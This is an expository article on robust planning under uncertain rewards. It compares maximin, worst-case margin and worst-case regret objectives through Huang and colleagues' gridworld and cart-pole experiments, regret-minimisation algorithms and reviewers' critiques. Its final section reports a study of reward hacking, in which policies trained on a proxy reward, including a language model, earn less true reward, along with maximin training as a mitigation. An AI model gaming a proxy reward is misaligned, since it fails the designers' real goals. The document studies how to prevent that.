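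## What worst-case planning makes an agent do, and what other objectives would change

An agent that maximises its worst-case return avoids anything that might be harmful, as long as it has another good way to reach its goal. Huang and colleagues tested this on a gridworld and on a cart that balances a pole. Other objectives over the same reward set can lead to quite different behaviour, and a policy that minimises worst-case regret is also much harder to compute.

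### A terrain the expert never crossed

In the gridworld, the expert's 10×10 map has four terrains in equal shares. In the published runs, the terrains' rewards are −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 10. On the agent's 50×50 map, a fifth terrain covers 20 percent of the cells. The agent learns from one expert policy, with ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.95. Huang and colleagues ran FPL for 5,000 rounds and averaged the policies from the last 2,500.

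For comparison, they planned a baseline policy using the true rewards of the four familiar terrains and a random reward between −1 and 0 for the fifth. Over 100 runs with the same expert, the maximin policy never entered the fifth terrain, while the baseline sometimes crossed it. The maximin policy also divided its steps among the other four terrains in roughly the same proportions as the expert.

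In a second version, each move had a 10 percent chance of going in a random direction. The maximin policy then kept further away from the fifth terrain. It still slipped onto that terrain occasionally, but much less often than the baseline entered it. A rough calculation, ignoring discounting, shows why keeping further away can be worthwhile. Suppose a cell of the fifth terrain may carry a penalty of 1 and a cell of grass carries a penalty of 0.1. If a random move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, each step taken beside the terrain has a 2.5 percent chance of ending on it, which adds an expected penalty of 0.0225. A detour over two more cells of grass adds a penalty of 0.2, so it is worth taking if it avoids at least nine such steps.

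The baseline makes the test rather easy to pass. In half of its draws, the fifth terrain's reward is above −0.5, so the terrain is no worse than the worst familiar one and the baseline has good reason to cross it. A more demanding comparison would set the fifth reward to −1 every time. That policy would probably avoid the terrain too, and computing it takes a single planner call. Huang and colleagues report how often each policy entered the terrain but not how much reward it earned, so the test doesn't show whether avoiding the terrain was worth any reward given up.

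A maximin agent will cross unfamiliar terrain if doing so guarantees a higher return than avoiding it. Suppose a one-cell-wide strip of such terrain, whose lowest possible reward is −1, separates the agent from the goal. The agent stands next to the strip on grass worth −0.1 per step, and the episode ends at the goal, n steps after the strip. Crossing guarantees a return of −2.9 + 12·0.95^n, while staying on the grass forever earns −2. The agent therefore crosses if the goal is at most 50 steps past the strip and stays on the grass otherwise. Opposite corners of a 50×50 map are 98 steps apart, which may be one reason Huang and colleagues kept only maps where the goal was reachable under every reward in the set.

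### One expert or two

Cart-pole is a standard control task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, earning a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. Huang and colleagues added two stretches of track that change the reward, a blue one from −1.2 to 0 and a yellow one from 0.6 to 1.8. Expert A trained with only the blue stretch, which subtracted 2 for each step spent there, and learned to stay further to the right. Expert B trained with only the yellow stretch, which added 2 per step, and also moved to the right.

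The agent then had to balance the pole with both stretches present and neither reward known. When it had only expert A's policy, it stayed in a narrow range slightly right of centre, where the gap between the two stretches lies. When it had both experts' policies, it used a wider range that extended further right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned from expert B that the yellow stretch is harmless.

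The constraints explain why the agent learned no more than that. Expert B earned more than 1,000 per episode. If its episodes lasted about 500 steps, it must have spent at least 250 of them on the yellow stretch. Let w be the unknown reward per step there. The expert could have earned 500 by staying off the stretch, so if it is within ε of optimal, 500 + 250w ≥ 500 − ε, or w ≥ −ε/250. The lowest possible reward is therefore practically zero. The agent no longer has a reason to avoid the yellow stretch, but it has no reason to seek it out, even though that could double its return.

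A designer can thus use a single demonstration to stop the agent from avoiding something unnecessarily, but the agent will then only be indifferent to it. To make a maximin agent seek something out, the designer needs evidence that reaching it has positive reward, such as an expert who accepts a known penalty to get there. As in the gridworld, the published results show where the agent spent its time but not how much reward it received.

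### The reviewers' objections

Reviewers of the paper by Huang and colleagues liked the theory better than the experiments. One called the two tasks "toy domains" and said the results were impossible to replicate because the paper left out details such as the number of experts, the number of demonstrations and how close to optimal the experts were. The published version specifies one expert with ε = 0.5 for the gridworld, but for the number of trajectories it only refers to an earlier analysis.

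Another reviewer found the assumptions very restrictive and suspected that they mainly served to let the authors borrow results from optimisation. This reviewer pointed out that the algorithms depend on the assumptions as much as the proofs do, and asked what would carry over if the assumptions failed. The paper's only answer is its extension to approximate planners. Two reviewers also objected to the word "safe", which in reinforcement learning usually refers to avoiding harm during training. A footnote in the published version defines a safe policy as one that is robust to misspecified rewards.

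The most substantial objection concerned apprenticeship learning, in which an agent tries to do at least as well as an expert whose reward it doesn't know. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire had formulated this as a maximin problem in 2007, also with linear rewards and a low-regret algorithm. One reviewer didn't see why their method would return a different policy from the paper's, and said the experiments should have compared the two.

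Huang and colleagues reply that a direct comparison isn't possible, because apprenticeship learning requires the expert and the agent to act in the same environment, and because someone would have to assign a reward to the unknown terrain. The first reason is sound for their maps. On a 10×10 map, the expert can reach the goal from the opposite corner in 18 steps, for a discounted reward of about 4. On a 50×50 map, the same journey takes 98 steps and the goal is worth 0.07, so matching the expert's total isn't a sensible target. The second reason applies to methods that plan with a single estimated reward, but not to a maximin version, where the adversary chooses the unknown weight. They could still have compared the two objectives on a map that the expert and the agent share.

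### Return, margin and regret

With μ_E for the expert's feature totals and V(w) for the optimal return under w, as before, three possible objectives for the agent are:

- **Worst-case return:** maximise the lowest value of w·μ over the reward set.
- **Worst-case margin:** maximise the lowest value of w·μ − w·μ_E, the agent's lead over the expert. This is the objective of Syed and Schapire's apprenticeship learning.
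- **Worst-case regret:** minimise the highest value of V(w) − w·μ, the agent's shortfall from the best policy for the true reward.

Huang and colleagues separate the first two with their example of a top and a bottom route, in which the expert takes the top one. With ε = 25, both rewards and all their blends fit the demonstration. Adding the third objective to their example gives a different best policy for each:

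| Policy | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Lowest return | Lowest margin | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 70 | 70 | **0** | 20 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | **90** | −10 | 10 |
| Top with probability 1/3, bottom with 2/3 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | −6.7 | **6.7** |

Apprenticeship learning takes only the top route because using the bottom route at all would earn less than the expert under reward 1. The maximin agent doesn't compare its reward with the expert's and takes the route that always earns at least 90. The regret-minimising agent compares its reward with the top route's under reward 1 and with the bottom route's under reward 2, so it mixes the two routes.

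The margin, w·(μ − μ_E), is as easy to optimise as the return because it is also linear in w, so the exact algorithm and FPL apply after subtracting μ_E from all feature totals. But maximising the worst-case margin leads to different behaviour towards features the expert used. In the cart-pole example, suppose the yellow reward can be anything between 0 and 2 per step. A maximin agent is indifferent to the yellow stretch. An agent that maximises its worst-case margin would use the stretch at least as much as expert B did, because it risks falling behind the expert if it spends fewer than 250 steps there. Both agents are equally cautious towards a feature the expert never encountered, because the expert's total for that feature is zero.

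Lazzati and Metelli point out that many imitation learning algorithms optimise a worst-case margin over some class of rewards. The advantage of this objective is that its guarantee doesn't require the expert to be nearly optimal. The agent can consider every reward in the class, and it needs the demonstrations only to estimate μ_E.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies this objective in single-step tasks, such as answering a prompt. A learner has to match a demonstrator to within α under all N rewards in a known class at once. In general, this takes on the order of (log N)/α² demonstrations for a fixed level of confidence. If the learner may return two or more answers and is scored on the best one, (log N)/α is enough, or about a hundredth as many for α = 0.01. To see why, suppose the demonstrator picks the better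 of two answers only slightly more than half the time. The learner has to work out which answer is better if it can return only one, but not if it can return both.

### Why regret is harder to minimise

For a fixed policy, finding the lowest return or margin means minimising a linear function over a convex set. Finding the highest regret means maximising V(w) − w·μ, which is convex in w and can have many separate peaks at the corners of the set. In the two-route example, let reward 1 have weight q and reward 2 weight 1 − q. The mixed policy has a regret of 6.7 at q = 0 and at q = 1, but none at q = 2/3, where both routes earn 90. A search that climbs from the middle will find one of the two peaks. With 25 features, the box has more than 33 million corners, and any of them could be the highest peak.

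Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved in 2009 that minimising worst-case regret is NP-hard when only the rewards are uncertain, as *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) notes. Lazzati and Metelli attribute the difficulty to the adversary having to maximise a convex function. A separation oracle for the reward set doesn't help, because the ellipsoid method can minimise convex functions but not maximise them.

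The problem is easy for a short list of candidate rewards w₁, …, w_m. The agent calls the planner once per candidate to compute V(w_i), then chooses μ to minimise the largest V(w_i) − w_i·μ. These expressions are linear in μ, so this is a maximin problem with known constants added. The solution also covers all weighted averages of the candidates, because V(w) − w·μ is convex in w and a convex function on a polytope is highest at a corner.

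*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that minimising regret is NP-hard even for a finite list of models when their transitions differ. The proof turns a logical formula into a planning problem. The agent's action in each state sets one variable to true or false, and each clause becomes a model in which the agent earns 1 if its choices satisfy that clause. A policy with no regret in any model exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. The best return in every model is 1, so regret here is 1 minus the return, and maximising the worst-case return is just as hard. The difficulty in this proof therefore comes from the uncertain transitions.

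Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier developed several methods for uncertain rewards. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses constraint generation:

1. Keep a list of pairs, each consisting of a reward and a rival policy that does well under it.
2. Find the policy whose highest regret over the listed pairs is lowest. This is a linear program.
3. Find the pair in the whole problem that gives this policy the most regret. If it gives no more than the listed pairs did, stop. Otherwise add it and return to step 2.

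In the example, the list starts with one pair, reward 1 and the top route. Step 2 returns the top route, and step 3 finds a second pair, reward 2 and the bottom route, which beats the top route by 20 under that reward. With both pairs on the list, step 2 returns the mixture, with a regret of 6.7. No pair gives a higher regret, so the method stops. Step 3 is the hard part because it becomes a mixed-integer program, whose whole-number variables represent the rival's choice of action in each state, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially.

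The purpose of that work is to decide how precisely a user has to specify the reward. Worst-case regret suits this because it is an upper bound on what the user could gain by answering more questions. With the mixture above, learning the true reward could improve the return by at most 6.7. We can't tell from a guaranteed return of 90 how much better the agent could do.

Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, avoid the hard step by first finding the nondominated policies, those optimal for at least one reward in the set. Only these policies can be the best rival. For a given rival with feature totals μ_g, the highest regret is the maximum of w·(μ_g − μ) over rewards w in the set, which is a linear problem. Solving this easy problem for each nondominated policy and taking the largest answer gives the worst-case regret. If linear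 inequalities describe the reward set, duality combines these problems into one linear program, and *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* credits such a program to Xu and Mannor. The optimal mixture doesn't need any dominated policies either.

Usually, though, there are too many nondominated policies for this to save much work, as Regan and Boutilier found in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*. They instead use a smaller, approximate set, and add and remove policies as the user answers questions. If the set lacks an important rival policy, the computed regret is too low.

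### How much the feedback leaves open

Lazzati and Metelli use worst-case loss to measure whether feedback about a reward is good enough for a given purpose. For planning, the loss is the regret, and for imitation, it is the difference from the expert's return. They recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit the feedback. If even this loss is too large, the designer has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

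This is more useful than asking only whether all the remaining rewards have the same optimal policy. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, an agent has three actions, which earn (1, 0, 0) under one reward and (1−Δ, 1, 0) under another. The optimal actions differ, but always taking the first has a regret of at most Δ. The best mixture takes the second action with probability Δ/(1+Δ). For Δ = 0.1 this is about 9 percent, and the worst-case regret falls from 0.1 to 0.091. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that mixing the first two actions equally also improves on always taking the first, but this is wrong for small Δ, because the equal mixture has a regret of 1/2 under the first reward.

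The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one given policy is than another, rather than planning. The difference in returns is linear in the reward, so solving two convex problems gives its lowest and highest possible values, and the best robust estimate is their midpoint. This avoids the difficulty with regret because the loss for a single number is highest at one of the two extremes.

In one example, an agent on a three-lane road can meet a ball, a square or a triangle. A simulated user values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, which makes always steering right better than always steering left by 0.39. The algorithm receives one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. After 1,200 iterations, it finds that this difference lies between −0.62 and 1.02. It returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits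 the feedback could have led to an error of 1.64.

The actual error was only 0.19, but the interval contains zero, so six pieces of consistent feedback about three unknown numbers were not even enough to determine which of the two policies Alice prefers. Planning with a single plausible reward would not have revealed this.

### Caution towards things that may be good

A maximin agent avoids an unfamiliar feature even if it is probably good. Lazzati and Metelli describe worst-case methods as potentially "overly conservative" for this reason, although they are referring to a method that minimises regret, and an agent minimising regret treats unfamiliar features very differently.

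Suppose an agent can cross an unfamiliar tile, whose reward may be anything from −1 to 1, or take a detour with a reward of −0.3. Crossing has a regret of 0.7 if the tile's reward is −1, and the detour has a regret of 1.3 if the tile's reward is 1. To minimise its worst-case regret, the agent crosses with probability 0.65. An agent that minimises its average regret under a uniform distribution always crosses, because the tile's average reward is 0, which is higher than the detour's.

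| Range of the tile's reward | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | detour | crosses with probability 0.65 | crosses |
| −10 to 1 | detour | crosses with probability 0.12 | detour |

In the second row, the agent that minimises worst-case regret still accepts a 12 percent chance of losing 10 to avoid missing a gain of 1.3. For a designer who wants to prevent rare but serious harm, this is a strong argument for maximising worst-case return, apart from the difference in computing time. The caution of worst-case planning is wasteful where possible harm is limited and missed opportunities forfeit a lot of reward, and an agent that never enters unfamiliar terrain also never learns the terrain's value.

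The average-case approach is the easiest to compute. The average of V(w) − w·μ over the reward set is a constant minus w̄·μ, where w̄ is the average weight vector, so one planner call on w̄ gives the policy that minimises this average. Lazzati and Metelli derive formulas for such averages. To avoid favouring some policies, they average over a region in which every deterministic policy has the same chance of being the expert's.

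Several other objectives lie between the average and the worst case. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, weigh a policy's performance under a best-guess model against its worst-case performance, and use parametric linear programming to compute all the efficient compromises. For uncertain rewards, the agent could maximise

(1−λ)·ŵ·μ + λ·(lowest return over P_R)

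where ŵ is the best guess and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of caution. This equals the lowest return over a smaller reward set, which one gets by moving every point of P_R towards ŵ until only a fraction λ of the distance remains. Any maximin algorithm can therefore solve it. To test w against the smaller set, the agent passes (w − (1−λ)ŵ)/λ to the original oracle.

In the two-route example, suppose the best guess is a blend that puts 80 percent of the weight on reward 1. Under that guess, the top route earns 94 and the bottom route earns 90. Choosing the top route gives up 20 units of guaranteed return for 4 units of expected return, so the agent takes it only if λ is below 1/6.

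If the designer has a probability distribution over rewards, the agent can maximise a percentile of its return, such as the level it exceeds with 95 percent probability. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* finds that some versions of this problem are efficiently solvable and others highly intractable. The problem is manageable when the reward weights are normally distributed. If their mean is ŵ and their covariance is Σ, the 5th percentile of the return is ŵ·μ − 1.645·√(μᵀΣμ). An ellipsoid of rewards gives the same formula for the guaranteed return if its axes are 1.645 times as long as those Σ describes.

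Bayesian methods infer such a distribution from demonstrations. Early work minimised the expected loss, and Lazzati and Metelli note that Brown, Niekum and Petrik generalised this in 2020 with risk measures. A common one is conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst few percent of cases. With 100 sampled rewards and a level of 5 percent, it is the average return under the five worst. This equals the lowest return under any weighted average of the samples that gives no sample more than 20 percent of the weight. These averages form a polytope, so the agent can again use a maximin algorithm. The result depends on the prior, especially for features that the demonstrations leave undetermined.

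### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

Designers often have a proxy reward that usually agrees with what they want, such as average speed when they want short commutes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than a trusted reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* defines the reward set as every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy on the state-action pairs the reference policy visits.

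Scale all rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Each member of the set is then r times the proxy plus √(1−r²) times a second reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary chooses the second reward so that it penalises the policy's departures from the reference as much as possible. With E for the policy's return under the proxy, the worst-case return is

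r·E − √(1−r²)·√(χ² − E²)

Here χ² measures how far the policy's state-action frequencies are from the reference policy's, as the average squared relative difference under the reference policy. Subtracting E² removes the part of this difference that the proxy accounts for. The set isn't convex, since it fixes the variance exactly, but adding all weighted averages of its members would leave every policy's guarantee unchanged.

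Every reward in this set gives the reference policy a return of 0, so a policy's worst-case return equals its worst-case margin over the reference policy, and the two objectives no longer conflict. If the policy uses a state-action pair that the reference policy never uses, the adversary can make that pair's reward arbitrarily low, as with an unbounded unfamiliar feature.

The experiments compare maximin training with ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty based on χ² alone. The tasks include traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, watering tomatoes in a gridworld and training a language model. The worst-case figures leave out behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

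| Task | True return, ORPO | True return, maximin | Worst-case return, ORPO | Worst-case return, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Maximin training lowered the true return by 25 percent in the traffic task, 27 percent in the tomato task and 35 percent for the language model. In the pandemic task it prevented reward hacking, since ORPO's policy did worse than the reference policy and the maximin policy did better. Part of the improvement in worst-case return comes from more accurate estimates of the state-action frequencies. When ORPO estimated these frequencies as carefully, its worst-case return rose to −13,500 in the traffic task and to −1.1 in the tomato task, where it was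 better than that of maximin training.

All the worst-case returns in the table are negative, although following the reference policy would guarantee 0. The training therefore didn't find the maximin policy in any of the five tasks, and in the traffic task its worst-case return was at least 268 below the best achievable. Because the training uses neural networks and a local search, it lacks the exact guarantees available for small problems.

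A variant assumes that the reward is linear in known features, which makes the reward set smaller. On that smaller set, its policies guaranteed 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, both better than the reference policy. When the evaluation used the true reward's features, some of which were missing in training, these guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The general maximin policies, which don't rely on the list of features, stayed at −0.06 and −1.11, so the linear variant was now worse than them in traffic but still better in the pandemic task.
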